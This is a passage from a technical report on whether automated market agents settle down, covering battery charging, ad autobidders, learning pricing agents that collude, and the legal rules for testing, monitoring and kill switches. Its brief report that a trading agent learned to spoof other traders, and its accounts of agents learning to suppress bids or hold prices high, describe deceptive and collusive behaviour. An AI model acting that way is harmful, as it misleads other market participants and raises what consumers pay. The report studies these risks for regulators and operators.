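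Lowering one hour's posted price by a few cents is a quick test for instability. If a large part of the fleet moves into that hour, small forecasting errors will cause large swings. The developer can repeat the test with more batteries, and with software from several makers instead of one, to see how much variety the fleet needs.

Delay is worth testing separately because it can undo a remedy that seems to work. Suppose the operator in the straight-line market moves the price only halfway towards each newly calculated level. At a ratio of 1.2, the price then goes from €60 to €49 and then to €50.10, instead of swinging ever wider. Half steps also stabilise prices at a ratio of 2.5. But if demand data arrive one interval later, prices at that ratio become unstable again, which a simulator that assumes instant data would not show.

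### Remedies

Letting devices bid removes the delay. Each battery, or a company acting for it, submits bids for how much it would buy at each price, and the auction finds prices that match the resulting demand. In the two-hour example, the auction could accept 50 batteries for each hour if bids can take the form "one hour of charging, whichever hour is cheaper". Contracts that let the retailer control the battery have the same advantage, because the retailer can carry out the schedule it bid even when prices are equal. But a retailer that controls a large fleet is also a price maker and may profit from holding some of it back.

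Staggering the response helps where prices have to be posted. The table shows the pattern the 100 identical batteries settle into if only some reconsider their charging hour each night and the rest repeat their last choice.

| Share that reconsiders each night | Charging in the busier hour | Price difference between the hours |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100 MW | €20 |
| One third | 60 MW | €4 |
| One tenth | 53 MW | €1 |

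The batteries still alternate, but the swings become small enough to ignore. However, a slow fleet also responds slowly to useful news, such as a forecast of strong wind. Under fixed tariffs, a random start time within the cheap period has a similar effect. In a simulation of ten US feeders by Jones and colleagues, electric cars that started charging as soon as the cheap period began raised the peak on residential feeders by 20 percent, while random start times lowered it by 5 percent.

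The operator setting the price can also correct it as it goes. Cavraro, Bernstein and Dall'Anese (2026), in *Demand Response Under Stochastic, Price-Dependent User Behavior*, treat each neighbourhood's demand as random, with a distribution that depends on the price, much like the distribution map in performative prediction. The operator starts with a rough estimate of how customers respond and sends out a price, then adjusts it according to how far the power measured at the substation is above or below the limit. These measurements compensate for errors in the estimate, and Cavraro and colleagues prove that the method is stable and close to optimal. Their model assumes that average demand falls linearly as the price rises, and it leaves out charging that customers merely postpone. The method could therefore keep demand below the limit during an event and still cause a rebound peak afterwards.

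None of these remedies protects a crowded neighbourhood unless the signal reflects the load on its local transformer. National bids can keep the national price steady while cars on one street draw far more than their share of power. There, the grid company needs a local price or direct limits on charging. In a randomised experiment with 202 electric-car owners in Alberta, Bailey and colleagues compared a fixed reward for off-peak charging with direct control, assigning the cars in groups of ten to hypothetical transformers. The reward more than doubled the number of overloads, while direct control halved it.

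## Checking whether automated advertising bidders settle down

An autobidder raises its bids when results exceed the advertiser's target and lowers them when results fall short. Rival autobidders do the same, so each correction changes the prices the others respond to. Like the electricity prices in the previous section, the bids may settle down or keep swinging.

### One multiplier for every bid

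Besides the budgets described in the first section, advertisers often give autobidders a *return-on-spend* target, such as paying at most $10 per sale on average. The autobidder then wins as much value as it can without exceeding that average. A click with a 20 percent chance of leading to a sale is worth $2 to an advertiser with this target. The *slack* is the total value won minus the total paid, and the advertiser meets its target as long as the slack isn't negative.

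As with a budget, the software usually bids each click's value times a single *multiplier*, m. Suppose three clicks are worth $4 each and the highest rival bids are $2, $3.50 and $5. With m at 1, the software bids $4 and wins two clicks for $5.50, which leaves $2.50 of slack. With m at 1.3, it bids $5.20 and wins all three for $10.50, which leaves $1.50. The third click costs more than it is worth, so a bidder seeking profit would refuse it, but this advertiser seeks value and can accept it because the average cost per click still meets the target.

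The software doesn't know rivals' bids in advance, so it adjusts m after each interval. One rule is

$$m_{t+1} = m_t\, e^{\eta u_t}$$

where u_t is the slack over the latest interval in dollars and η is the step size. With η at 0.1, slack of $1.50 raises the multiplier by 16 percent, and a shortfall of $1.50 lowers it by 14 percent.

In a second-price auction, the winner pays the runner-up's bid, which is the runner-up's value times its multiplier. A bidder that raises its multiplier therefore makes its rivals pay more even for clicks it still loses, which reduces their slack. Their software responds by lowering their bids, much as it does when a budget drains too fast.

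### Cycles among three bidders

*Complex Dynamics in Autobidding Systems* (Paes Leme, Piliouras and colleagues, 2024) studies software that adjusts each multiplier continuously, at a rate equal to its slack. It proves that two bidders settle down if the multipliers stay within bounds and the values vary enough to make ties unimportant.

The point where the two bidders settle can depend on their starting multipliers. Suppose bidder A values one click at $2 and another at $1, while bidder B's values are the other way round. If both start with the same multiplier, each wins the click it values more, and both multipliers move to 2. Each bidder then pays $2 for a click worth $2 to it. But if A starts slightly ahead, B faces a higher price and lowers its bids. That lowers A's price, which leads A to bid even higher. A can end up winning both clicks for $3 while B wins nothing.

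Three bidders may never settle. In the researchers' example, A sets the price that B pays, B sets the price that C pays, and C sets the price that A pays. When A raises its bids, B has to lower its bids. C can then raise its bids, which forces A to lower its own, so the multipliers keep cycling. Simulations from different starting points ended up in the same cycle.

The same reasoning applied to larger rings of bidders. With four bidders, an increase in A's multiplier fed back around the ring to raise it further, and the ring settled with alternating high and low multipliers. With five, the multipliers cycled. When the researchers linked nine bidders in three rings, the multipliers oscillated at two frequencies at once and never exactly repeated.

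Whether the bidders settle down also depends on the payment rule. In one simulated market, the researchers charged winners a mixture of their own bid and the runner-up's bid. The cycles stopped once the runner-up's bid counted for less than about 85 percent of the payment. The researchers also proved that every such market settles at a multiplier of 1 in a pure first-price auction. This result applies only to software that scales all its bids equally, which may not be the best strategy in a first-price auction.

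### Chaos in the smallest market

The cycles reported in 2024 were still fairly predictable. Anagnostides, Gemp and colleagues (2026) showed in *Chaos in Autobidding Auctions* that such bidding can also be chaotic, meaning that tiny differences in the starting bids grow until long-range prediction is impossible.

Their smallest example is the market with two bidders and two clicks, but with software that adjusts in separate steps. If both multipliers equal m, each bidder wins its $2 click and pays m dollars. The slack is 2 − m, so

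$$m_{t+1} = m_t\, e^{\eta(2 - m_t)}$$

| Step size η | Multiplier in successive rounds |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1, 1.65, 1.97, 2.00, 2.00 |
| 1.10 (the logarithm of 3) | 1, 3, 1, 3, 1 |
| 1.5 | 1, 4.48, 0.11, 1.85, 2.32, 1.44, 3.34, 0.45 |

When the bids are close to 2, each update multiplies their distance from 2 by about 1 − 2η, where η is the step size. The bids therefore settle if η is below 1, and overshoot by more each time if it is above 1.

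With a step size of 1.5, the price of the same $2 click falls from $4.48 to 11 cents in one round. Small differences in the starting multiplier also grow quickly. If it starts at 1.01 instead of 1, it is 0.73 instead of 0.45 after seven rounds, and 4.11 instead of 2.84 after eleven.

Anagnostides and colleagues prove that this market has a path that repeats every three rounds when the step size is about 1.61 or more. A theorem of Li and Yorke then implies that the market also has cycles of every length, and infinitely many starting points whose paths repeatedly come together and separate. The theorem does not show that a typical campaign would begin at one of these points.

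An advertiser who looks only at averages might not notice any of this. In the two-round cycle, each bidder pays $3 and then $1, which averages $2 and meets its target exactly. The chaotic case also averages out, because the multiplier is a running record of past slack. If it stays within bounds, the average slack has to be close to zero.

A natural fix is to stop the multiplier from falling below 1, since bidding less than a click's value never helps this kind of bidder. Anagnostides and colleagues found that this floor replaces the chaos in their example with a two-round cycle. But with the floor, the multiplier no longer fully reflects past overspending. With a step size of 1.5, it alternates between 1 and 4.48, so each bidder pays an average of $2.74 for a $2 click and misses its target.

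### How far the chaos results reach

Few operators would let software more than quadruple its bids in one update, but the slack in the formula covers the whole period since the last update. If the market sells ten such pairs of clicks between updates, a step size of 0.15 has the same effect as 1.5 did with one pair. Software that is stable when it updates every minute may therefore become unstable if it updates every hour with the same step size.

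The two-bidder result also relies on both bidders starting with exactly the same multiplier. Another example from Anagnostides and colleagues avoids this by having only one autobidder, which buys clicks that have *reserve prices*, the lowest prices the seller will accept. Each click is worth $1, and the reserve prices are spread evenly from zero upwards. A multiplier of m wins m dollars of value at a cost of m²/2, so the best multiplier is 2. The autobidder adds η times the slack to its multiplier, which settles if η is below 2. When η is 3, the multiplier moves chaotically, and the autobidder meets its target but wins only about $1.33 of value on average instead of $2. This is because it buys overpriced clicks when its multiplier is high, then has to bid low to make up for them.

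To show that chaos doesn't require large steps, the researchers returned to continuous adjustment and designed a market that imitates Chua's circuit, an electronic circuit known for its chaotic voltages. Three bidders' multipliers follow the circuit's three variables. Raising one bidder's multiplier mostly pushes its rivals' multipliers down, so the researchers added helper bidders whose multipliers move in the opposite direction to the originals. With these helpers, an increase in one bidder's multiplier can also push another's up.

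Anagnostides and colleagues prove that such a market can approximate the circuit's equations as closely as desired. Their evidence that the resulting market is itself chaotic comes partly from a simulation, in which small differences grew about tenfold every 16 units of model time.

The continuous result depends on carefully chosen values and reserve prices, and the simpler examples depend on large steps. Neither measures how often real auctions cycle or become chaotic. The models also keep the available clicks and their values fixed. Real traffic changes all day, which could break up a cycle or make one harder to see.

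### Budget pacing and a market that responds too strongly

*Analysis of a Learning Based Algorithm for Budget Pacing* (Hajiaghayi and Springer, 2022) studies a bidding rule for advertisers with a budget. Two major companies were using variants of the rule at the time. After each period, the software multiplies its average bid by its target spending and divides by its actual spending.

If spending is proportional to the bid, one correction is enough. Suppose instead that spending is proportional to the bid raised to the power k. If k is 1.5, a bid that is 10 percent too high is followed by one that is 5 percent too low. If k is 2.5, the next bid is 13 percent too low and the one after that is 24 percent too high. Bids settle only if k is between 0 and 2. As k rises above 2, bids first alternate between two levels and eventually become chaotic.

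The rule has no step size to set, so the instability here comes from the market. An operator can estimate k by raising bids 1 percent and measuring the percentage change in spending. Correcting by the square root of the ratio would keep bids stable for k up to 4, but would adjust them more slowly when k is small.

Hajiaghayi and Springer also tested the rule on a day of recorded bids from Yahoo's search auctions and found that it kept spending at a nearly even pace. Like other replays, the test leaves out how rivals would react to the bidder's own bids.

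Some budget rules settle when everybody uses them. *Pacing Equilibria in Abstract Mechanisms* (2026) proves this for software that lowers its multiplier after overspending and raises it after underspending. The result requires payments that rise fast enough when all bids rise together, as they do in first-price auctions, and small random changes to the values. This matters in practice because autobidders manage budgets mainly with a single multiplier, according to *Nash Equilibria in Auctions with Pacing Strategies* (2026).

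### A guarantee that does not need settled bids

Designing autobidders that always settle may be impossible. Even finding a settled set of multipliers for budget-limited bidders in second-price auctions is computationally hard in general. Researchers have therefore studied how well the market works while the bids are still changing.

They usually measure this by *liquid welfare*, the most that advertisers would be willing to pay for what they receive. For one advertiser, it is the smaller of its budget and the value of what it wins at its target price. An advertiser with a $1,000 budget and a target of $10 per sale contributes $800 if it gets 80 sales and $1,000 if it gets 150. The measure does not depend on what the advertiser actually pays.

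*Budget Pacing in Repeated Auctions* (2022) proved that when all bidders use a certain budget rule, expected liquid welfare is at least half the best possible, minus an error that becomes relatively small over many auctions. In *Autobidders with Budget and ROI Constraints* (2023), Lucier, Pattathil and colleagues extended the guarantee to advertisers with both budgets and return targets. Their software keeps one multiplier for each limit and bids with the lower one. It starts with a safe bid and updates both multipliers after every auction, so the advertiser always stays within both limits over the whole campaign.

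The proof covers two cases. In the first, an advertiser bids at least what a click is worth at its target price and still loses, so the winner pays at least that much. Total payments can't exceed liquid welfare, which limits the welfare lost in this case. In the second, the budget keeps the advertiser's bids lower than that, and the advertiser is spending at about its planned rate, which is the most it could have contributed. The factor of one half arises because the argument uses liquid welfare twice, once for what advertisers receive and once as a ceiling on what they pay.

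Half of the best possible value is a low standard, and bidders can settle close to it. In the two-click market, suppose each bidder values a different click at $10 and the other at $1. The best allocation gives each bidder their favourite click and is worth $20. If one bidder wins both clicks, the total is $11, or 55 percent of the best. The guarantee allows this outcome, even though the other bidder gets nothing.

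The guarantee from Lucier and colleagues requires small steps, so it covers almost none of the cases where large steps cause chaos. With ten bidders, values of at most 1 and a million auctions, the largest allowed step is about 0.004. Bids can still cycle slowly, and in their simulations the bids did not always settle, although liquid welfare remained high.

All bidders also have to run the same algorithm. Lucier and colleagues consider this reasonable when the advertising platform supplies the software. Aggarwal and colleagues describe a result that allows different algorithms when each advertiser's only constraint is a budget. If each advertiser does as well as it could have done with the best single multiplier, liquid welfare is at least about 41 percent of the best possible.

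An advertiser may care more about its own results than about whether bids settle. Lucier and colleagues prove that, against steady competition, the shortfall from the best fixed multiplier grows no faster than the number of auctions to the power 7/8. For some other algorithms, the power is 1/2. After a million auctions, these bounds are about 178,000 and 1,000, ignoring constant factors. In simulations, the shortfall seemed to grow more slowly than the number of auctions even when bids did not settle, so the software may do better in practice than the proven bound.

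### Learning bidders that keep bids low

Autobidders that maximise value have no reason to leave slack in their constraints, whereas learning agents that maximise profit have a reason to keep prices low. The auction's rules affect whether the profit-maximising agents succeed in keeping them low.

Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, let two Q-learning agents bid repeatedly for an item worth 1 to each of them. The agents could bid in steps of 0.05 up to 0.95 and retained nothing from earlier auctions except their estimates of what each bid was worth. The researchers ran 1,000 experiments of a million auctions each. Bids rose to the competitive benchmark of 0.95 in second-price auctions but ended up averaging 0.24 in first-price auctions.

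Suppose both agents bid 0.20 in a first-price auction. Each wins half the time and earns 0.40 on average. If one tries 0.25, it wins every time and earns 0.75, while its rival earns nothing and starts to try other bids. The winner earns most by bidding just above its rival, so it stays near the bottom of the range, and the two can return to equal low bids. In a second-price auction, the winner would pay 0.20 whether it bid 0.25 or 0.90. It gains nothing by lowering its bid, so the two are less likely to return to equal low bids.

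The researchers found that a simple remedy was to tell the agents after each auction the lowest bid that would have won. As in the pricing experiments by Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, an agent could then update its estimates for options it hadn't tried. It learned that returning to 0.20 would have lost, and first-price bids rose to the competitive level. Google began giving buyers this information when its ad exchange adopted first-price auctions. The remedy works only if the bidding software uses the information to update its estimates for untried bids.

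Adding a third bidder raised revenue but did not remove the effect. The effect may still be specific to this setting, because the agents were identical and the item was always worth the same to both. *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* (2023) likewise stresses that the low revenue came from specific versions of Q-learning with symmetric bidders. According to *Gradient Dynamics in First-Price Auctions* (2026), earlier theoretical work had not shown that simple learning rules bring first-price auctions to the second-price outcome.

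Bids can also be low because one agent manages several advertisers, a version of the shared-provider problem discussed earlier. Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Coordination of Value-Maximizing Bidders*, study an agent that lets only the client with the highest value bid. Unlike the Q-learning agents, this software is designed to suppress bids. If two clients value a click at $5 and $4 and the best outside bid is $2, the price falls from at least $4 to $2.

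### When lower ad bids mean lower shop prices

Low advertising bids cost the platform money, but they can help shoppers. *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (Zhao and Berman, 2025) studies sellers who learn both what to charge for a product and what to bid for a sponsored position.

The researchers added an advertising auction to the market that Calvano and colleagues used. Some shoppers look only at the sponsored product, while the rest compare both sellers. Each Q-learning agent chose from 15 prices and 10 bids and could see its rival's last price but not its rival's bid. The researchers repeated each simulation 1,000 times.

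When all shoppers compared both products, the learning sellers charged about 1.70, above the competitive price of 1.47. As the share of shoppers who saw only the sponsored product grew, the learning sellers eventually charged less than competing sellers would have.

Competing sellers bid high for the sponsored position when many shoppers look only at that position. In the model, a seller needs two paid clicks for each sale, so any increase in the cost of a click adds twice as much to the cost of a sponsored sale. Sellers pass part of this added cost on to shoppers. The learning agents settled on lower bids, which reduced their costs and made lower prices more profitable.

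Zhao and Berman show that this doesn't depend on the details of the learning algorithm. Two sellers who colluded perfectly would bid almost nothing for the sponsored position and win it at random. If enough shoppers look only at that position, the product price the sellers choose together is still below the competitive price. A collusion test would therefore need to check ad bids to detect the coordination and product prices to detect the benefit to shoppers.

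The platform can gain too, because extra sales bring in more commission. In the simulations, raising the reserve price for ads did not help the platform, since it pushed the agents further towards low bids. Raising the commission increased the platform's profit, and shoppers and sellers still benefited.

The researchers also examined more than 2,000 search terms on Amazon. Where they estimated both high search costs and heavy use of pricing algorithms, prices tended to be lower than either factor alone would suggest. This fits the model but is weaker evidence than the simulations, because the researchers inferred algorithm use from how sellers' prices moved together. They could not observe whether the software learned or also chose the ad bids.

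### What to log and vary

Daily averages can hide both problems, so an operator needs records at the speed at which the software updates.

- **For each update**, log the multiplier, the slack, the spending, the step size and the time since the last update. Also record when a cap or floor changed the result.
- **For each auction**, or a random sample, log the estimated value, the bid, the price, the reserve price and the lowest bid that would have won. A platform can also record which bidder set the price, which reveals rings like the one with three bidders.
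- **For sellers that also choose product prices**, log the price and the advertising cost per sale together.

Regular reversals in the multiplier suggest a cycle. Bids that stay far below estimated value suggest suppression, but a tight budget also lowers bids, so the operator should check which limit was holding them down. The changes below help separate the causes, and should preferably be tried in a simulator where all the bidders can respond.

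| Change | What it reveals about swings | What it reveals about low bids |
|---|---|---|
| Halve the step size | Swings that stop came from overshooting, while slower cycles that remain probably come from how the bidders set one another's prices | Little for a fixed rule, but a learning agent's bids may change with its learning rate |
| Update more or less often | If longer intervals start the swings, too much slack builds up between updates | Little |
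| Change one starting multiplier by 1 percent | Rapidly separating paths suggest chaos, and a different lasting winner suggests several possible outcomes | A return to similar low bids suggests that chance at the start is not the cause |
| Hold one bidder's multiplier fixed | If the others settle, that bidder was part of the loop | Rivals that never learn to outbid a fixed low bid may be exploring too little |
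| Switch between first-price and second-price payment | Swings may stop under first-price rules | Bids may fall under first-price rules |
| Reveal the lowest winning bid | Little, unless the software uses it to set the multiplier | A rise towards the competitive benchmark suggests that the agents had too little information |

The operator should repeat these tests with more bidders and with different software, since three bidders can cycle even when any two of them would settle. It should also test the effect of reporting delays, because sales may appear in the data hours after the clicks.

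## Setting limits, monitoring and legal duties

Most of the tests described so far are voluntary, but in some markets the law requires an operator to test an agent, limit its orders, monitor it and name the people responsible for it. These requirements guard against malfunctions much better than they guard against an agent that works as intended and earns more by withholding supply or matching its rivals' prices.

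### Before an agent trades

The most detailed rules for EU financial markets are in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), usually called RTS 6. An investment firm must test a trading algorithm outside its live systems before deploying or substantially updating it. The tests must check that the algorithm does nothing unintended, does not contribute to disorderly trading and keeps working in a stressed market. A person chosen by senior management must then authorise its use. The firm must also set limits on the number of instruments and trading venues, the size of positions, and the price, value and number of orders.

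It is harder to define an update for an agent that keeps learning. In February 2026, the EU's financial markets regulator, ESMA, published a non-binding briefing for national supervisors (ESMA, 2026). According to the law firm CMS's summary, *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, firms must retest an algorithm after any change that may alter its behaviour or risk. Retraining would normally qualify. An agent that updated itself after every trade would need constant approval, so a firm would probably have to deploy a frozen policy and treat each retrained version as a new release.

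RTS 6 requires a record of when each change happened, what it was, who made it and who approved it. For a learning agent, the firm should also keep the reward function, the training data and the versions it rejected. As the battery example showed, an owner who selects the most profitable version can undo price-taker training without changing any code.

Automatic checks then apply to every order. Price collars block orders priced outside a set range, and other limits cap order size and the number of messages. After a set number of repeated executions, the system must switch the strategy off until a designated employee turns it back on.

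Firms also have to adjust their risk limits when changes in liquidity alter the impact of their orders. The square-root law gives one way to do this. With the earlier values, an order for 1 percent of daily volume moves the price by 0.1 percent. If volatility doubles, a firm has to cut the order to 0.25 percent of volume to keep the impact at 0.1 percent, so a limit fixed at 1 percent would be four times too high.

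These checks block orders that are too large, so none of them would stop a battery from withholding capacity by trading 75 megawatts instead of 100.

### While it trades

Under RTS 6, both the trader in charge and an independent risk function must monitor the algorithm in real time, and alerts must follow within five seconds of a problem. A separate system looks for signs of manipulation. The firm must check once a year that its systems can handle twice the highest message volume of the previous six months.

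The firm must also have a *kill switch* that can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders. Using it can move the price. In the first section's auction, withdrawing the 20-megawatt battery would raise the price from $80 to $120. RTS 6 therefore requires firms to be able to shut an algorithm down without causing disorder, so a large battery would need a fallback, such as a fixed schedule that reduces its output gradually.

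A firm that buys its trading software remains fully responsible for how it trades. CMS reports that ESMA expects firms to be able to suspend the software without the provider's consent, and says that algorithms should be explainable, which is difficult to achieve with a neural network. The EU's AI Act adds little because it does not currently class trading as a high-risk use.

REMIT, the EU regulation on energy market integrity, sets similar but less detailed rules for wholesale energy. ACER's *REMIT Quarterly Q1 2026* (2026) explains that since May 2024, companies that trade algorithmically have had to test and monitor their systems, set trading thresholds and prepare for failures. They must notify ACER and their national regulator, and keep certain records for five years. From 29 October 2027, transaction reports will include a code for the algorithm behind each order. These codes would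 help regulators find shared software only if firms using the same product report the same code.

Enforcement is still modest. At the end of June, ACER had 453 potential breaches of all kinds under review (ACER, 2026), while fines over the year to March totalled just over €1.2 million. ACER also has new powers to investigate cross-border cases itself, which it planned to start using in the second half of 2026 (ACER, *REMIT Quarterly Q4 2025*).

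The US has no single equivalent of RTS 6. The Securities and Exchange Commission's Market Access Rule requires brokers to keep automatic pre-trade limits under their own control and their chief executives to certify the controls every year. For futures, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission adopted principles in 2020 that leave exchanges to decide which controls traders need. The federal electricity regulator relies mainly on banning manipulation and requiring accurate information.

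In Australia, the financial regulator's market integrity rules require brokers to review automated order systems before using them and to be able to suspend them immediately. In the electricity market, participants must give a brief, specific and verifiable reason for each rebid. They may not submit a bid without a genuine intention to honour it and a reasonable basis for making it. A learning agent should therefore log which input changed, such as a price forecast, because "the policy chose it" is unlikely to count as a verifiable reason.

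### Manipulation without intent

Under US law, spoofing requires an intent to cancel the order, and other manipulation charges generally require intent or at least recklessness. Byrd's agent, described earlier, learned to spoof although nobody told it to deceive other traders. A prosecutor would probably have to show what the people who deployed such an agent knew.

Liability that depends on what a developer knew can discourage testing. If a developer finds that an agent spoofs in a simulator and deploys it anyway, the test results are evidence of knowledge. Without them, the developer could plead ignorance. A legal duty to test removes much of the advantage of not testing.

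The gap is smaller in the EU, where the Market Abuse Regulation and REMIT cover orders that are likely to send false signals or produce an artificial price, largely regardless of intent. Intent still matters for attempted manipulation and serious criminal cases. Honest traders also move prices, so regulators who judge orders by their effects have to decide which effects are legitimate.

### Collusion without agreement

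Competition law has a similar gap. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) explains that many jurisdictions, including the US, require evidence of overt communication before they treat high prices as illegal collusion. If two separately trained batteries each learned to trade 50 megawatts instead of 60, they would probably be within the law, even though a cartel would have traded the same amounts.

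Recent measures mostly target software that competitors share.

| Measure | What it restricts | Would it reach separately trained agents? |
|---|---|---|
| California's Assembly Bill 325, in force since January 2026 | Use of a common pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy, or coercing others to adopt its prices | Not without a conspiracy or coercion |
| New York's rental law, in force since December 2025 | Setting rents with software that combines several landlords' data | Not if each agent learns only from its owner's data |
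| US settlement with RealPage, announced in November 2025 | One provider's use of competitors' private data | No |
| US Senate bill S.232, introduced in January 2025 | Pricing algorithms that use competitors' private data | Not if they see only public prices |

California's law also makes it easier to bring a case, because a plaintiff no longer has to allege facts that rule out independent action. The settlement stops RealPage from using competitors' private data to calculate rents, and any private data its models learn from must be at least a year old.

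US courts seem to be drawing a similar line. In a Cato Institute article, *Are Algorithms Enabling Automated Collusion?*, Gardner and Londoño (2026) compare two cases about Rainmaker, a tool that recommends hotel prices. Las Vegas hotels defeated a claim over a version that used only public market data, but an appeals court revived a case about Atlantic City in which private data were at issue.

Rules about private data might not cover what Eschenbaum found among Australian batteries. A provider can protect its other clients' profits without showing any client a rival's data, for example through the shared default settings described earlier. If the battery owners did not know about this, it would also be hard to prove that they had agreed to anything.

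### Requiring a learning rule that does not collude

Another approach is to regulate how well a seller responds to its market, whether or not it communicated with anyone. This is measured by regret, a term used earlier to mean the shortfall from the best single policy in hindsight.

Werner's pricing game shows why that version is too weak here. In the game, 60 customers buy from the cheapest seller, and sellers with equal prices split them evenly. Suppose two sellers both charge 4 in one round out of three and 1 in the other two.

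| One seller's prices | Profit when the rival charges 4 | Profit in each round when the rival charges 1 | Average profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 1, 1 (as charged) | 120 | 30 | 60 |
| 3 in every round | 180 | 0 | 60 |
| 3 instead of 4, otherwise unchanged | 180 | 30 | 80 |

No single fixed price would have earned more than 60 against the same rival prices, so the seller has no *best-in-hindsight regret*. It could still have gained 20 per round by replacing every 4 with a 3. This is its *swap regret*:

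$$\text{Swap regret} = \max_{\sigma}\;\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[u_t(\sigma(a_t)) - u_t(a_t)\right]$$

Here a_t is the price charged in round t, u_t gives the profit from each possible price in that round, and σ is a rule that replaces each price with another or leaves it unchanged. A *no-swap-regret* algorithm brings this number to zero over time, whatever its rivals do.

Such algorithms are said not to collude because a colluding seller must keep passing up a profitable price cut. A seller that keeps its price at 4 while its rival does the same builds up swap regret. If no seller has swap regret, their prices approach a *correlated equilibrium*, in which nobody can gain by consistently replacing one price with another. In many standard pricing models, the prices in such an equilibrium are competitive.

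Hartline and colleagues turn the idea into an audit. The regulator collects a seller's prices, its sales and the probabilities with which its algorithm chose each price, and then estimates what other prices would have earned. An earlier version of the audit worked only if the algorithm tried every price at least occasionally. The 2025 version allows untried prices, but the seller passes only if its regret would be low under every outcome that fits the data. The regulator does not need the algorithm's code, and a pass applies only to the period audited.

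The audit's main weakness is that the regulator may not know the seller's costs. In the first section's example, two sellers with no costs charge the monopoly price of $6. If each unit had cost them $3, $6 would have been the competitive price. An auditor who accepts $3 as a possible cost would therefore pass both sellers. Hartline and colleagues found the same problem in simulations with Q-learning sellers and concluded that regulators must also investigate which costs are reasonable.

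Audits would be especially difficult with batteries, because their main cost is the value of their stored energy. An audit that left out this value would penalise owners for waiting for a better price, but letting owners choose the value themselves could excuse almost any withholding.

*Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026) argues that audits detect collusion but don't prevent it, and proposes a training method aimed at the threats of punishment that sustain it. The method would probably leave some prices high, since many of the simulated sellers described earlier kept prices high without effective threats.

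### The 2026 critique of bans on information exchange

Some proposals would stop algorithms from exchanging information, even indirectly through their prices. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, argue that such rules would also outlaw competitive learning.

Their proof uses a situation in which the best action changes halfway through. Suppose there are 1,000 rounds.

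| | First 500 rounds | Last 500 rounds | Total if always chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | +½ per round | −1 per round | −250 |
| Action 2 | −1 per round | +1 per round | 0 |
| Action 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The learner does not know that a change is coming, so to avoid swap regret it has to choose action 1 throughout the first half, which earns 250. It can choose action 1 for at most 250 rounds of the second half; beyond that, it would have regret for not replacing action 1 with action 3. It has to choose action 2 in the remaining 250 or more rounds. Its total is therefore at least 250, although no fixed action earns more than 0.

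The learner does better than any fixed action because its choices follow what its opponent is doing, and so contain valuable information, in the technical sense, about the opponent. Hartline and colleagues prove that for a broad class of gradually adapting opponents, there are games in which no-swap-regret learning always creates such information. A ban on all implicit exchange would therefore also ban algorithms that find competitive prices.

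The result is a good argument against a blanket ban, but it is weaker against the measures in the table above because it does not show that a seller needs its rivals' private records to compete. The paper also describes the California and New York laws as complete bans on algorithms, which overstates them. The paper says that its examples are worst cases, and it favours closer scrutiny of shared providers and the data they combine from competitors.

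### Agents that avoid dominated actions

*Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (Nisan and Zerah, 2026) identifies a larger class of algorithms that reach competitive prices. A *domination-avoiding* agent learns to stop using an action if some other action would have done better in nearly every round so far. The class includes all no-swap-regret algorithms and many simpler ones. Nisan and Zerah also prove that low best-in-hindsight regret does not guarantee competitive prices, by constructing algorithms that have it and still collude.

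In a market like the one that Calvano and colleagues used, the highest price earns less than a slightly lower one whatever the rival charges, so both agents eventually drop it. The next price down is then a bad choice against every price the rival still charges, and this repeats until only prices near the competitive benchmark remain. Nisan and Zerah prove that two such agents almost always end up within two price steps of the benchmark. With Calvano's 15 prices, that means within about 0.08 of the benchmark price of 1.47, far below the monopoly price of 1.93.

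The proof requires both sellers to use such an algorithm, and it doesn't cover agents that accept a loss now for a larger gain later. Q-learning agents like Calvano's do this, which is how they can learn to avoid a price war, but so does any battery that charges at noon to sell in the evening. A rule that allowed only short-sighted learning would prevent some collusion, but it would also remove much of what makes storage useful. A developer could keep some of that usefulness by calculating the value of stored energy separately and letting the short-sighted learner choose only the bid, but that value would then need its own audit.

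### Changing the market instead of the agent

Regulators could measure concentration by software provider as well as by owner. The usual index sums the squares of percentage market shares. Ten equal owners score 1,000, but if two providers each bid for five of them, the provider-level score is 5,000. Under US merger guidelines, a market above 1,800 is highly concentrated. In the intervals that Eschenbaum used to detect restraint, 83 percent of the profit that restraint protected went to batteries with a different owner, so an analysis based on ownership would miss most of the effect.

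Making participants declare their provider would cost little, but capping each provider's share would cost more because the best forecaster might have to turn customers away. A cap of 30 percent, roughly where Eschenbaum's pattern begins, would require at least four providers. The estimated cost to consumers is only $5.5 million a year, so even a modest loss of forecasting quality could outweigh the cap's benefit, at least until the battery fleet grows.

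Limiting disclosure would make it harder for agents to watch their rivals but would also make batteries worse at deciding when to sell. Batteries missed far fewer easy profits after the Australian reform described earlier. That reform is already a compromise, since the operator publishes each region's total stored energy within minutes but individual batteries' levels only the next day. Secrecy may also do little to prevent collusion, which Calvano and colleagues found in later work was only modestly weakened when rivals' actions were harder to observe. A large provider would still see its own clients' data, so less public information could strengthen its advantage over smaller providers.

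A cap on bids limits how far withholding can raise the price, but it can also make a battery sell too early. If a battery's bid is capped at $100 per megawatt-hour at six o'clock and its energy is worth $150 at seven, selling at the cap wastes $50 per megawatt-hour. The owner could avoid the sale by offering nothing, so the cap would need to come with a duty to offer. Some US grid operators instead replace a supplier's offer with an estimate of its costs when local competition is weak. For batteries, that estimate would have to change with the value of stored energy.

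Clearing the market less often gives agents fewer chances to learn and to punish one another. Frick's agents, for example, would need almost three years to reach high profits in half-hourly auctions, compared with less than six months in five-minute ones. But firms can train agents in a simulator, and longer intervals reward fast resources such as batteries less precisely. Clearing more often lets prices follow supply and demand more closely, but also lets a rival respond to a price cut sooner.

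A change to the auction rules can sometimes remove a tactic much more easily. In the Spanish case described earlier, traders allegedly flooded the exchange to be first in the queue. ACER reports that since March 2023 the queue has depended on the best price instead of arrival time.

### Are existing law and competition enough?

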